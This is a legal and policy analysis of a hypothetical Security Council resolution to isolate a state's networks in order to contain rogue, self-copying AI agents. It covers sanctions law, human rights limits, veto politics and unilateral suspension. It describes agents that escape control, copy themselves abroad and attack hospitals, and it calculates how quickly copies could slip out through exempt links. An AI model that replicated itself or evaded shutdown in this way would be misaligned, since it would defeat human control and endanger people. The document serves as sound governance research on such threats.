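Paragraph 4 would probably be the hardest to negotiate, because an expert report would help trigger the isolation of a whole country. The Council has accepted automatic triggers before. Under resolution 2231 of 2015, on Iran's nuclear programme, earlier sanctions would return thirty days after a complaint unless the Council voted to keep them lifted.

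The committee would work like existing sanctions committees. According to the UN Secretary-General's *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2664 (2022)* (2023), each of these consists of all the Council's members, rules on exemption requests and can issue guidance to governments. They normally decide by consensus, so one member could hold up a hospital's request. The exemptions in paragraph 5 should therefore apply automatically, leaving the committee to consider additional ones. The end date prevents a permanent member from keeping the measures in place indefinitely by vetoing a decision to lift them.

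### From the Council to the carriers

Article 48 of the Charter lets the Security Council decide whether all UN members or only some of them must carry out its decisions. The Council could therefore address only the host state's neighbours, the countries where its cables land and the governments that license its satellite services. That would be quicker to organise, but carriers elsewhere could pick up the traffic, so the draft addresses all states.

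In the United States, section 5 of the United Nations Participation Act of 1945 would supply most of the legal authority to carry out the resolution. The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Economic and communication sanctions pursuant to United Nations Security Council Resolution*, applies "notwithstanding the provisions of any other law", so the President would not need a separate power in telecommunications law. A person who wilfully breaks an order risks a fine of up to $1 million and twenty years in prison. The power covers only measures that the Council "has decided, pursuant to article 41", which is a good reason for the resolution to name the article and use the word "decides".

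The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel considered such a cut while Iran was holding American diplomats hostage. *The President's Authority to Take Certain Actions Relating to Communications from Iran* (1979) concluded that Article 41 would "at the very least" cover severing a country's transmission links, but that the First Amendment, which protects free speech and the right to receive ideas from abroad, would still limit the President when carrying out a Council decision. A ban on particular Iranian broadcasts would need a compelling reason and a narrow scope. Severing every telephone, postal and satellite link would face a less demanding test because it would apply regardless of what anyone was saying.

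The Office of Legal Counsel doubted that severing the links would achieve much, since television crews could carry film out of Iran and transmit it from elsewhere. Someone could also carry a copy of the agents across a border on a disk, but the agents could not use disks to direct an attack minute by minute, so a cut would do more against them than against film crews. The draft's first cut should also pass the easier constitutional test, because it selects networks by where the agents are running rather than by the opinions the networks carry.

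Britain's *United Nations Act 1946* lets the government apply Article 41 measures by Order in Council, a form of executive legislation, and provide for the trial and punishment of offenders. Ministers need no vote before making the order, but they must lay it before Parliament afterwards. The order must also stay close to the resolution. In *Ahmed* (2010), the UK Supreme Court quashed asset freezes made under the Act, partly because the government had gone further than the Council required. India's *United Nations (Security Council) Act, 1947* gives its government a similar power, including over conduct outside India.

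The European Union usually carries out UN sanctions for its 27 member states, although it is not itself a UN member. Its governments first agree unanimously on a foreign policy decision. They then use Article 215 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union to adopt a regulation that applies directly to companies throughout the EU. A carrier would have a weak argument that Article 215 does not cover communications. Although the article concerns "economic and financial relations", the EU used it in 2022 to stop operators, including internet providers, from carrying the Russian channels RT and Sputnik, and the EU's General Court upheld the ban.

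Speed is a bigger concern. The Council created a humanitarian exemption for its asset freezes in December 2022, and the EU added it to several of its own regimes only in February 2023, according to Global Sanctions' *UN Humanitarian Exemption*. Governments would have to move much faster against agents that can copy themselves in hours, probably by using national telecommunications powers until an EU regulation was ready.

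### Conflicting treaties and contracts

Governments could suspend most service under Article 35 of the ITU Constitution without relying on Article 103 of the Charter. They would need Article 103 to override obligations that Article 35 does not clearly suspend, such as the duty to maintain circuits, agreements between neighbours on carrying each other's traffic, and the founding agreements of jointly owned satellite systems. Paragraph 3 creates the obligation that Article 103 places above these treaties, because it uses the word "shall". Trade law is less of an obstacle, since the World Trade Organization's agreement on services has an exception for action that the Charter requires.

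Article 103 refers only to international agreements. Some lawyers would extend it to customary international law, the unwritten rules that states follow as law, because resolutions would otherwise be easy to evade. Others object that this goes beyond the text. The article does not mention private contracts either, so a carrier that dropped a customer in the host state might face a claim for damages.

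The Council closed that gap in its 1993 sanctions on Libya by ordering states to ensure that Libyan parties could not bring claims over contracts that the sanctions had disrupted. President Clinton's executive order applying the 1994 arms embargo on Rwanda likewise set aside earlier contracts, licences and international agreements. Paragraph 6 of the draft combines these approaches. Without it, small carriers might wait for legal advice before acting.

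### Limits on the Council's powers

Article 24 of the Charter requires the Council to act in accordance with the UN's purposes and principles. The purposes include maintaining peace and promoting respect for human rights, but they are too general to show how long the Council may keep a country offline. At San Francisco, Egypt proposed that collective measures for peace should conform to justice and international law. The proposal fell short of the required two-thirds majority, partly because opponents feared it would hamper the Council in an emergency.

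Peremptory norms, such as the bans on genocide and torture, set a firmer limit because states may never depart from them. Judge Elihu Lauterpacht argued in a 1993 case about Bosnia that Article 103 cannot make a resolution prevail over them. Cutting communications would not normally breach such a norm, but it might if governments kept the cut in place to stop food reaching a starving population.

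The ordinary human rights treaties are harder to apply because states, not the Council, are parties to them. The European Court of Human Rights required clear language in *Al-Jedda*, so a resolution that ordered states to take "all appropriate measures" against the agents would be a poor basis for cutting off millions of people. The draft orders the cut expressly and limits it.

Article 41 does not mention proportionality. Some lawyers think the Charter's purposes and human rights law require the Council to act proportionately, while others think the Council is free to choose any measures. Either way, drafters would have to make the measures proportionate, because some courts that review national orders carrying out the resolution will apply that requirement.

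### Whether a court could enforce the limits

The case of Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, is the best evidence that courts can restrain the Council, at least indirectly. In 2001 a Council committee put him on a list of people associated with Al-Qaida and the Taliban, and an EU regulation froze his assets. A lower EU court held in 2005 that it could test the underlying resolution only against peremptory norms, and rejected his claim.

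The EU's Court of Justice reversed that judgment in 2008. It held that it was reviewing the EU regulation, not the resolution, and that the regulation had to meet the EU's own standards of fundamental rights. It annulled the freeze on Kadi because he had never been told the evidence against him and so could not defend himself. It left the freeze in force for up to three months so that the EU could correct the procedure. The EU listed him again, and in 2013 the Court upheld the annulment of that listing because the authorities had not substantiated any of their allegations. By then the Security Council's committee had removed him from its list.

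There is a serious case against letting courts review Council resolutions. The San Francisco conference did not accept a Belgian proposal that would have let states ask the world court whether a Council decision infringed their essential rights. In 2012 the appeals judges of the Special Tribunal for Lebanon refused to review the resolution that established the tribunal, because they found no legal standard for judging the Council's assessment of a threat. Switzerland's highest court has given a Council sanctions listing priority over ordinary human rights. If every national court could refuse to apply a resolution, states could not count on one another to carry it out.

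*Judicial Control of Security Council Decisions*, Wolfrum's draft report for the Institute of International Law, found that direct review of resolutions was rare and that most control came through national and regional courts. Cases increased after the Council turned to sanctions on named people. Wolfrum knew of no case in which those forced to implement sanctions had claimed that this infringed their own rights. Carriers might bring such a case if ordered to isolate a state, because they would lose business and have to stop serving customers who had done nothing wrong.

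Courts can therefore limit how governments carry out a resolution, but none has an established power to strike the resolution down. *Kadi* would help the owner of a listed data centre more than a resident of a country that had lost all service, since the resident would not have been secretly accused of anything. If the Court of Justice annulled an EU isolation regulation, EU members would still have to comply with the Security Council's resolution, but the regulation would no longer bind carriers. Frankfurt and Amsterdam host two of the five exchange points that Vermeer names as carrying an outsized share of international backbone traffic. The Court could avoid reopening these links immediately by again delaying the effect of its ruling, and even a one-month delay would outlast the draft's first term.

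### What human rights bodies say about shutdowns

The UN human rights office (OHCHR) concludes in *Internet shutdowns* (2022) that blanket shutdowns "can never be justified". It accepts targeted ones only in the most exceptional circumstances, when nothing else would prevent the harm. Even then, the government must have a precise and public legal basis, choose the least intrusive option and prove that it has done so. OHCHR adds that states must apply Articles 34 and 35 of the ITU Constitution subject to human rights law, so a suspension that the ITU rules permit may still be unlawful.

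These conclusions do not bind the Council, but they matter to the states carrying out its order, most of which are parties to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Experts disagree about whether these states owe duties to people inside the host state. *Scenario 24*, a hypothetical case from CCDCOE, a cyber defence centre in Estonia, reports that most of the Tallinn Manual's experts thought such duties require physical control over the territory or the person. A minority thought that power over a person's ability to exercise the right was enough, and *Scenario 24* adopts their view. On the majority's view, a government that cuts off a foreign country's communications from its own soil owes that country's residents nothing under the covenant, which seems too lenient on the government when the effect on residents is so direct.

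OHCHR's evidence mostly concerns governments that cut off their own people. A coalition of civil society groups counted 931 shutdowns in 74 countries between 2016 and 2021, and violence spiked after many of those that governments had justified on grounds of public safety or national security. This is a strong reason to doubt that shutdowns calm unrest, but little evidence about whether they would contain software. The evidence of harm applies better to an isolation resolution. The World Bank estimated that shutdowns cost Myanmar nearly $2.8 billion between February and December 2021.

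The Council has not adopted OHCHR's rule. El Kadouri (2024), in *Wavering resolutions*, reviewed 340 Council resolutions for Access Now and found that most contained little or nothing about the digital side of human rights. In resolution 2720 of December 2023, the Council recognised that civilians in Gaza needed telecommunications, but it did not mention the shutdowns there or demand that anyone restore service. Drafters of an isolation resolution could not assume that governments would infer protections for civilians that the text omitted.

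### Why aid needs working links

The Council's general humanitarian exemption would not fill this gap, because it applies only to asset freezes, and a cut in communications is not an asset freeze. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2664 (2022)*, which passed by fourteen votes to none with one abstention, allows payments, goods and services for humanitarian aid and basic needs despite a UN asset freeze. HLS PILAC (2023), a Harvard programme on law and armed conflict, called it a "landmark shift" because it covers all of the Council's asset freezes, including new ones unless the Council decides otherwise. If the Council had frozen the assets of the host state's telephone company, the resolution would let an aid agency pay its telephone bill, but it would not let a foreign carrier connect the agency's calls.

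An exemption for aid workers also has to cover the services they depend on. The UN Secretary-General reports that the Council's restrictions on banking have left aid organisations in North Korea without a payment channel, so they carry cash into the country. They also need the sanctions committee's approval to bring in certain telecommunications equipment. In an isolated state, an agency might have a working satellite phone but be unable to pay its staff because the local bank was offline. The exemption should include some bank connections and the systems hospitals use to order medicine.

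Carriers might cut even exempt links for fear of breaching sanctions. The Secretary-General describes banks that stopped serving aid organisations for the same reason. In Somalia, transactions that had been on hold for weeks went through within days after the Council adopted an exemption and governments discussed it with banks and aid groups. A carrier facing American criminal penalties would need similar reassurance, preferably a published list of the connections it may keep open.

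The agents could escape through any exempt link. The committee could limit each one to 1 megabit per second, enough for calls and email. At that speed, copying a one-terabyte file abroad would take about three months. Agents that controlled a hundred such links could do it in less than a day, so the panel would have to monitor the links as well as slow them down.

### Whether isolation would still be necessary

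Isolating a state is hard to justify if the agents have already left it. In the RAND crisis exercise, participants learned that uncontrolled agents were responsible for the cyberattack about a week of game time after it happened, when the agents were already spreading through networks around the world. The scenario was invented, so it does not show how fast real agents would move, but a Council that waited for firm attribution could easily face the same problem.

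Cutting off the host state's communications might still help if that state held most of the agents' computing power, or if it kept reinfecting countries that were removing their copies. The Security Council would need evidence of at least one of these conditions. If copies were equally common elsewhere, isolation would hurt the host state's population and barely slow the agents. Renewal after 30 days should depend on whether attacks and new infections traced to the host state have fallen.

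The Council would also have to consider narrower measures. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI is working towards "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", but that powerful systems run on many computers and have "no single plug to pull". A developer's shutdown tools would do little against copies on machines the developer does not control. Vermeer mentions cutting power to a group of data centres or a region as less damaging than a nuclear pulse. In the host state, however, only the uncooperative government could order that peacefully.

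The draft resolution has two stages because a partial network cut is the best remaining option only while the agents are on known machines. The second stage, a national cut with a few exemptions, would conflict with OHCHR's absolute rule against blanket shutdowns because it is still very close to one.

### Neighbours that depend on the host state

A landlocked neighbour may reach the internet mainly through the host state. In 2011 most of Armenia lost its connection for several hours after someone in Georgia damaged a cable. In a similar scenario from CCDCOE, one state disconnects its networks from the world. A neighbour whose only provider depends on those networks loses most of its service, and its hospitals, banks and police can barely work.

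The Tallinn Manual takes the view that cutting off a state's internet violates its sovereignty to the extent that it interferes with inherently governmental functions, even if nobody intended that result. Britain and some other governments do not accept sovereignty as a separate rule of this kind. CCDCOE finds the law unsettled on whether the state causing the outage would be liable for cross-border harm when there is no physical damage.

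A Council decision would weaken the neighbour's legal complaint, since UN members have agreed to carry out such decisions, but it would not make the harm proportionate. Under Article 50 of the Charter, a state that faces special economic problems from carrying out enforcement measures has a right to consult the Council about them. Twenty-one states used this right after the 1990 embargo on Iraq, but the article does not guarantee compensation.

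Carriers could reduce the harm by refusing traffic from the host state's addresses while accepting the neighbour's traffic along the same cable. This would fail if the agents controlled equipment on the route or machines in the neighbouring country, because they could then send data under the neighbour's addresses. The committee should therefore arrange satellite capacity or a route across another border before the wider cut begins.

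## How a veto would block isolation

A single permanent member could defeat the hypothetical isolation resolution, however many governments supported it. Whether one would veto it depends mostly on which state hosts the agents. The veto would still matter after adoption, because later votes would decide how long the isolation lasted and who monitored it.

### Counting the votes

Under Article 27(3) of the Charter, a substantive decision needs nine votes, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". A draft with fourteen votes in favour therefore passes if the one vote against comes from an elected member, but fails if it comes from a permanent member.

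A permanent member that wants to block a draft "has only to cast a negative vote", according to the International Court of Justice's *Legal Consequences for States of the Continued Presence of South Africa* (1971). The Council has never required all five permanent members to vote yes, although Article 27(3), read literally, seems to. In the Namibia case, South Africa argued that the Council's request for an opinion was invalid because two permanent members had abstained. The Court rejected this argument, finding that Council members had consistently treated voluntary abstention as no bar to adopting a resolution and that UN members generally accepted this practice.

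A draft can therefore pass by nine votes to none with six abstentions, even if all five permanent members abstain. In December 1973, the ten elected members adopted a resolution on a Middle East peace conference without any permanent member voting in favour. In January 2020 the Council renewed aid deliveries into Syria by eleven votes to none, with France the only permanent member in favour.

A government can abstain to allow a measure without endorsing it, as China and Russia did in 1993 when the Council tightened the sanctions on Yugoslavia. A resolution to cut off a state's communications would probably need at least one permanent member to abstain in the same way.

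A draft can also fail without a veto if seven members withhold their support. On 30 October 2026 Russia proposed extending the UN peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara for a year. The vote was three in favour, one against and eleven abstaining, so the United States did not need its veto (Lederer, 2026, *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*).

Procedural decisions, such as adopting an agenda, also need nine votes, but the veto does not apply to them. A permanent member friendly to the host state therefore could not use its veto to keep the Council from discussing the agents.

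### Why a state can veto measures against itself

Article 27(3) also provides that "a party to a dispute shall abstain from voting", but only on decisions under Chapter VI of the Charter, on peaceful settlement, and under Article 52(3), on settlement through regional bodies. Isolation would come under Chapter VII, so a permanent member that hosted the agents could veto its own isolation.

The split goes back to the Yalta conference of February 1945. The United States and Britain thought that no government should be the judge in its own case. The Soviet Union would not join an organisation that could take enforcement action against it without its consent. They agreed that a great power involved in a dispute would have to let the Council recommend a settlement, but could stop the Council from using coercion.

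The duty to abstain might still apply to a milder step, such as investigating the agents under Article 34, because that article is in Chapter VI. But the International Court of Justice held in the same opinion that the duty applies only once the Council has determined that a dispute exists and that the member concerned is a party to it. The Council had listed Namibia as a "situation", and nobody had asked it to treat the matter as a dispute. A permanent member hosting the agents could likewise insist that the matter was a technical situation rather than a dispute.

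The duty to abstain under Article 27(3) is now almost never applied. Opinio Juris' *The Curious Article 27(3) of the UN Charter* (2008), a blog post about a French ceasefire draft, called it "little-used". In 2022, Russia vetoed a draft resolution deploring its invasion of Ukraine. Norway objected that Russia, as a party, should have abstained in the spirit of the Charter, but the veto stood.

### Votes that resemble an isolation resolution

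No vote since 1970, when Britain and the United States vetoed the Rhodesia draft, is a close match. These votes at least show when permanent members have been willing to protect themselves or others:

| Date | Subject of the draft | For | Against | Abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1986 | Compliance with the World Court's judgment against the United States over Nicaragua | 11 | 1 | 3 | Vetoed by the United States |
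| February 2022 | Russia's invasion of Ukraine | 11 | 1 | 3 | Vetoed by Russia |
| May 2022 | New sanctions on North Korea | 13 | 2 | 0 | Vetoed by China and Russia |
| August 2023 | Renewal of sanctions over Mali | 13 | 1 | 1 | Vetoed by Russia |
| March 2024 | Renewal of the expert panel on North Korea | 13 | 1 | 1 | Vetoed by Russia |
| November 2024 | Protection of civilians in Sudan | 14 | 1 | 0 | Vetoed by Russia |
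| September 2025 | Renewal of sanctions on Sudan | 15 | 0 | 0 | Adopted |
| September 2025 | Ceasefire in Gaza | 14 | 1 | 0 | Vetoed by the United States |
| September 2026 | Renewal of the expert panel on Iran | 11 | 2 | 2 | Vetoed by China and Russia |

### If a permanent member hosts the agents

A permanent member that hosted the agents would gain most from a veto. It would avoid a binding duty to disconnect its own data centres, and other governments would have no Council order to cut it off. The nearest comparisons are the American veto of 1986 and the Russian veto of 2022, which both governments cast even though neither draft resolution contained sanctions.

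A permanent member would almost certainly veto a resolution to isolate it. The sponsors might still call a vote to put the veto on record.

A narrower measure has a better chance of passing if the government knows it has lost control of the machines. The government might welcome an order for foreign carriers to drop traffic from a few listed data centres while its engineers worked on them. But such a government is no longer refusing to act, and it could ask other states for that help without a resolution.

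### If the host state has a powerful ally

When a permanent member protects an ally, it often also protects itself. For fourteen years the Council had unanimously renewed the panel that investigated breaches of the sanctions on North Korea. Russia vetoed the renewal in March 2024, after North Korea had begun supplying it with munitions for the war in Ukraine. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee* records an American accusation that Russia cast the veto because the panel had started reporting Russia's own violations. South Korea's ambassador compared the veto to destroying a security camera to avoid getting caught. Russia called the panel biased and said the sanctions had lost their relevance. The American explanation is more convincing, because Russia would have had little reason to veto a panel that produced only trivial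 reports.

A host state's ally could have similar motives. The ally's companies might own the data centres or sell computing power to whoever let the agents run, and inspectors would find the contracts.

Alliances also change. CSIS's *Russia's Veto* (2024) notes that Russia had earlier supported very strong sanctions against North Korea. Russia and China both voted for a series of these sanctions between 2006 and 2017 because North Korea's nuclear tests worried them too. An ally might likewise vote for sanctions if rogue agents attacked its own banks or power grid.

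The ally would most likely veto cutting off the whole country. It might abstain on a cut limited to listed data centres if the agents had harmed it, or if the host government had embarrassed it by ignoring its private requests.

An ally that let the resolution pass could still obstruct it afterwards. The Council restored an expert panel on Iran in September 2025, but the panel never began work because members had to agree on its experts by consensus, according to Nichols (2026) in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*. A dispute about the Iran sanctions committee also kept the Council from agreeing on who would lead its committees in 2026. Massoud (2026) reported in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* that the deadlock had lasted eight months by August.

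The drafters of the hypothetical isolation resolution should name the experts on its technical panel in the text, or let the Secretary-General appoint them without Security Council members' approval. If an ally of the isolated state later used its veto to end the panel, other governments could set up their own, as several did for North Korea. Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) mentions this as an option for Iran. Such a team can publish evidence, but it cannot add a data centre to the Council's list.

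### If the host state has no protector

Sudan comes closest to this case, though the Council's record there is mixed. In September 2025 the Council unanimously extended an arms embargo and targeted sanctions for another year, although members disagreed over whether the text should mention the worsening war (United Nations, *Security Council Renews Sudan Sanctions Regime, Unanimously Adopting Resolution 2791 (2025)*, 2025). Less than a year earlier, Russia alone had vetoed a draft on protecting Sudanese civilians, arguing that this was the responsibility of Sudan's government.

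A state without a firm ally can still benefit from a veto, because a permanent member may strongly object to the precedent a resolution would set even if it cares little about the host state. Russia, which wants AI handled outside the Security Council, or the United States, which has its own developers to protect, might vote against a loosely worded resolution for this reason.

If the agents were attacking hospitals abroad and the draft resolution named the host state and the networks concerned, the Council would probably adopt it, with China, Russia or both abstaining. Adoption would be much less certain if the agents had only copied themselves. The sponsors would also need nine votes, and neighbours that depended on the host state's cables might persuade elected members from their region to abstain.

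### When a veto keeps measures in place

The Council needs a new resolution to lift measures that have no end date, and any permanent member can veto it. During the 1990s the United States and Britain would not agree to end the embargo on Iraq, although support for it had faded. The Council lifted most of it only in May 2003, after the two countries had invaded Iraq and removed its government. Similarly, a host state that had got rid of its agents could remain disconnected if one permanent member distrusted it or wanted to keep the leverage.

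In the 2024 debate on North Korea, Russia objected to sanctions that never expire, and China's ambassador said they should not be "set in stone". Before the vote, Russia had asked for a clause that would end all the sanctions after a year unless the Council renewed them. The sponsors refused, presumably because Russia could then have ended the sanctions alone by vetoing their renewal.

The Mali case suggests that they had reason to worry. The Council had to renew its travel bans and asset freezes there every year. Mali's military government, which was working with Russian mercenaries, wanted the sanctions lifted. In August 2023 Russia vetoed the renewal, and the sanctions ended. Russia's veto on North Korea ended only the panel, because the sanctions themselves had no expiry date.

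The 30-day limit in the hypothetical resolution rules out indefinite isolation, but it also lets an ally that abstained on the first vote end the cut a month later by vetoing renewal, even if the agents are still running. A first term of 90 days would reduce that risk but would do considerable harm to the population. The Council could instead provide that the cut ends when a named group of experts certifies that attacks from the host state have stopped, with a fixed final date in case the experts cannot agree.

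### The snapback on Iran

The Council found another way round the veto in resolution 2231 of July 2015, which endorsed a deal under which Iran limited its nuclear programme and the UN lifted its sanctions. The United States and its European partners wanted to be able to restore the sanctions without Russia's or China's consent if Iran broke the deal.

They did this by reversing the question on which the Council would vote. Under paragraph 11, as UN News (2025) describes it, a participant in the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance". The Council then had to vote within 30 days on a draft to continue the sanctions relief. If it did not adopt the draft, the old sanctions returned automatically. A permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could therefore veto the draft, and Russia and China could not use their vetoes to stop the sanctions from returning.

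France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered the process in August 2025. On 19 September the draft to continue sanctions relief failed without anyone needing to veto it, with four votes in favour (Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia), nine against and two abstentions. A week later a Russian and Chinese proposal to extend resolution 2231 by six months failed by the same count. The sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September, New York time.

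Russia and China disputed the use of the snapback. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*, Russia's ambassador saw no legal, political or procedural reason to invoke it and called the three European governments "chronic violators" of the deal. China blamed the crisis on the United States, which had left the deal in 2018. The British ambassador replied that the resolution required only that one participant give notice of what it believed to be significant non-performance.

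The British reading fits the text better because Resolution 2231 does not make the trigger depend on the other participants' agreement or on the notifying government's own record. But the objection about breaches has some basis. In 2020 the United States tried to use the same mechanism after leaving the deal, and thirteen of the Council's fifteen members refused to recognise the attempt.

After the September 2025 votes, Russia's ambassador said "there has been no snapback and there will be no snapback", as the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* records. Russia and China maintain that resolution 2231 expired that October and ended the matter. According to Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), they do not recognise the revived sanctions committee or consider themselves bound by the sanctions. In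 September 2026 they vetoed the renewal of the committee's expert panel, and Russia was still contesting the legality of the Council's meetings on Iran in late October, according to PressTV's *China slams US policy on Iran as Russia rejects legality* (2026).

The mechanism therefore did what its drafters intended on paper, but two permanent members do not apply the result.

### A trigger agreed in advance for rogue agents

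The Council could adopt a similar trigger before any emergency, so that no permanent member could later block a cutoff alone. It might decide now that a government's refusal to stop verified attacks by rogue agents is a threat to the peace. Carriers everywhere would then have to cut off the networks concerned within a day of an expert finding, unless the Council voted otherwise.

For that reason, the five permanent members would be unlikely to accept it. The Iran snapback restored measures the Council had already adopted against one named country, and Iran had received sanctions relief in return. A general trigger would apply to countries nobody could name in advance, including the permanent members and their allies. The five would probably demand an exemption for themselves, and other governments would resent it.

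Article 39 also poses a legal difficulty because it requires the Council itself to determine whether a threat exists. A general finding, like the Council's 2001 finding on terrorism, would help, but the experts would still decide when it applied to a particular state. The host state could argue that the Council had delegated a decision it must make itself. The Council could answer that objection with a quick confirming vote, but a permanent member could then veto the measure.

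The timing would also have to change, since thirty days is far too long to wait when responding to rogue agents. A trigger that works within hours leaves little time to check the evidence, so a mistaken finding could disconnect a hospital or a neighbouring country before anyone corrected it.

A disputed trigger would weaken isolation more than it weakened the sanctions on Iran, because a single well-connected state that rejected the trigger could keep the agents online.

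A snapback would be more useful at the end of an isolation. Suppose the Council had cut off a host state and its government then agreed to admit inspectors. The Council could suspend the cutoff and provide that it would resume within 24 hours if the inspectors reported that the government had denied them access. The Council would already have found a threat and chosen the measures, and the host state would gain by accepting. A refusal of access would also be easier to verify than a claim about what software was doing. Permanent members might agree to this arrangement because it would make them more willing to reconnect the country early.

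### Attempts to restrain the veto

Since April 2022, General Assembly resolution 76/262 has required the Assembly to meet within ten working days of any veto. Other governments can demand an explanation at that meeting, but they cannot override the veto. On 1 October 2026 the Assembly discussed the Chinese and Russian veto on the Iran panel. *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that China defended its vote by blaming American policy, while the European Union argued for keeping the panel. The Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, conceded that such debates "cannot substitute for effective Security Council action".

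That meeting took place on the tenth working day after the veto. The Assembly could meet much sooner in an emergency with fast-moving agents, but a permanent member ready to veto isolation has presumably already accepted that it will face some public criticism.

Other proposals rely on permanent members to limit their own use of the veto. In 2015 France and Mexico proposed that permanent members voluntarily give up the veto in cases of mass atrocities. A code of conduct from the same year commits its signatories not to vote against credible draft resolutions to end or prevent genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. France and Britain support the code, but China, Russia and the United States do not. The code would rarely cover rogue agents, which might shut down a country's power grid without anybody committing one of those crimes.

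Some lawyers argue that a veto is unlawful if it shields genocide or aggression, because both breach peremptory norms. No court has set aside a veto on that ground, and a government's failure to control software would be a poor case for testing this argument.

Formal abolition of the veto is even less likely. Under Article 108 of the Charter, an amendment needs a two-thirds vote in the General Assembly and ratification by two thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Any one of the five can therefore block abolition.

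### The veto as a safeguard

The veto's defenders argue that it keeps the Council from ordering action that would lead to war between great powers. All five permanent members have nuclear weapons. If nine governments could order the isolation of one of them, it might ignore the order, which would discredit the Council, or resist it by force. Defenders also cite the League of Nations. The United States never joined it, Japan, Germany and Italy withdrew, and the League expelled the Soviet Union after it invaded Finland.

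This argument is a serious one if the host is a permanent member. A sudden loss of international links could interrupt diplomatic channels just when leaders needed them, and a nervous government might mistake it for the start of an attack. Emergency exemptions would reduce that danger if the government trusted them. Refusing to authorise the cut might be better than risking nuclear war, even though the agents would remain online.

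The argument is weaker when the target is a permanent member's ally, unless that member would fight to protect it. It is weaker still for a state with no protector, where a veto might serve only to avoid an awkward precedent. Ending the North Korea panel is hard to justify on these grounds, since fourteen years of expert reports had not brought the great powers close to war. But Article 27(3) does not distinguish between these cases, and a permanent member can veto a resolution without giving a reason, even if it only wants to protect a data centre contract.

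## What states could lawfully do without the Council

After a veto, governments would keep whatever rights they held before the vote. They would have no binding order to cite when asking reluctant neighbours to cooperate, and Article 103 of the UN Charter would not lift their other treaty obligations. They could still stop service on their own networks. They might justify some further steps by pointing to the host state's wrongdoing, but destroying a cable would be much harder to justify.

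### Suspending service at the same time

Article 35 of the ITU Constitution gives each government its own right to suspend service with the host state, without having to show that the host state broke the law. If forty governments notified the ITU on the same morning that they were using this right, their joint suspension may therefore be retorsion, an unfriendly act that breaks no legal duty and needs no justification. Governments could use it even if the agents had only copied themselves and harmed nobody abroad.

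States have no general duty under international law to keep dealing with one another. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States did not unlawfully intervene in Nicaragua's affairs by cutting aid and imposing a trade embargo. But it found that the embargo broke a 1956 treaty of friendship between the two countries. Suspending communications would likewise be unlawful if a government had promised the host state in another treaty to keep the links open.

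A state that notifies the ITU late might still have the right to suspend communications. During mass protests in 2011, Egypt cut its networks off from the world without informing other states. According to CCDCOE, the Tallinn Manual considers that suspension to have been within Egypt's rights, although Egypt had not met its duty to give notice. On this view, giving notice is a duty but not a condition of the right to suspend.

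Governments could also prepare for a joint suspension. Articles 42 and 43 of the ITU Constitution let members make special and regional arrangements on telecommunications, as long as these do not cause harmful interference or technical harm to other members' services. A group of governments could agree in advance which links each would drop and which hospitals would stay connected.

Each government would still need legal authority over its own carriers. The American and British statutes for carrying out UN sanctions cover only Article 41 measures, so neither government could use them after a veto. The main American law on emergency sanctions, passed in 1977, does not let the President restrict personal communications that transfer nothing of value. Opderbeck (2026) notes in *Untwisting the Security of Undersea Internet Cables* that American officials have suggested since the Obama administration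 that the President has other emergency powers to shut down the internet.

A joint suspension binds only the governments that join it, and a single transit state can defeat it by refusing to join. If a neighbour of the suspended state kept open one link of 100 gigabits per second, the agents could send a one-terabyte copy of themselves through it in 80 seconds. The other governments would have trouble recognising that traffic arriving through the neighbour. They could suspend service with the neighbour too, since Article 35 of the ITU Constitution does not require a reason. But that would punish a country for doing what Article 38 calls for, and the neighbour's other neighbours might also refuse to join.

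### Promises made in trade agreements

The World Trade Organization's (WTO) General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) is the treaty most likely to conflict with a cutoff. It requires members to treat one another's service suppliers alike, and cutting off one country would treat its suppliers worse than others. For any service a member has agreed to open to foreign suppliers, the telecommunications annex also requires it to give them access to public networks on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, including to move information across borders. A cutoff could suddenly end that access for an accounting firm in the host state that serves clients abroad over the internet.

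The annex permits measures needed to keep messages secure and conditions needed to protect the technical integrity of networks. These exceptions would suit blocking listed data centres better than isolating a whole country. To isolate a country, governments would rely on the security exception in Article XIV *bis*, which covers action that a member "considers necessary" for its essential security interests in time of war "or other emergency in international relations".

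WTO panels have interpreted the same words in other trade agreements. In a 2019 case about Russian limits on Ukrainian goods in transit, the panel held that it could decide for itself whether an emergency existed. It described an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. In 2020 another panel accepted that Saudi Arabia's break in relations with Qatar qualified. But it rejected the defence for Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute a pirate broadcaster, because that failure had almost nothing to do with the emergency.

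A campaign of attacks on foreign hospitals that the host government refused to stop would very probably qualify as a crisis in international relations, and cutting the links that carried the attacks would be obviously connected to it. If the agents had only copied themselves, the isolating states would have to show that relations had already broken down over the issue. They could not use the separate exception for action required by the UN Charter, because a vetoed resolution creates no obligation. Trade law is unlikely to stop a short emergency cut, since even a successful complaint would take many months and WTO remedies normally don't cover past harm.

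### Countermeasures

Countermeasures are otherwise unlawful acts that a state takes to make another state stop breaching international law. Governments would have to justify their actions as countermeasures if they went further than Article 35 allows, for instance by letting circuits to the host state decay or by jamming its satellite links. The articles on state responsibility, completed in 2001 by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the conditions for countermeasures. The articles are not a treaty, but courts treat many of them as statements of customary law.

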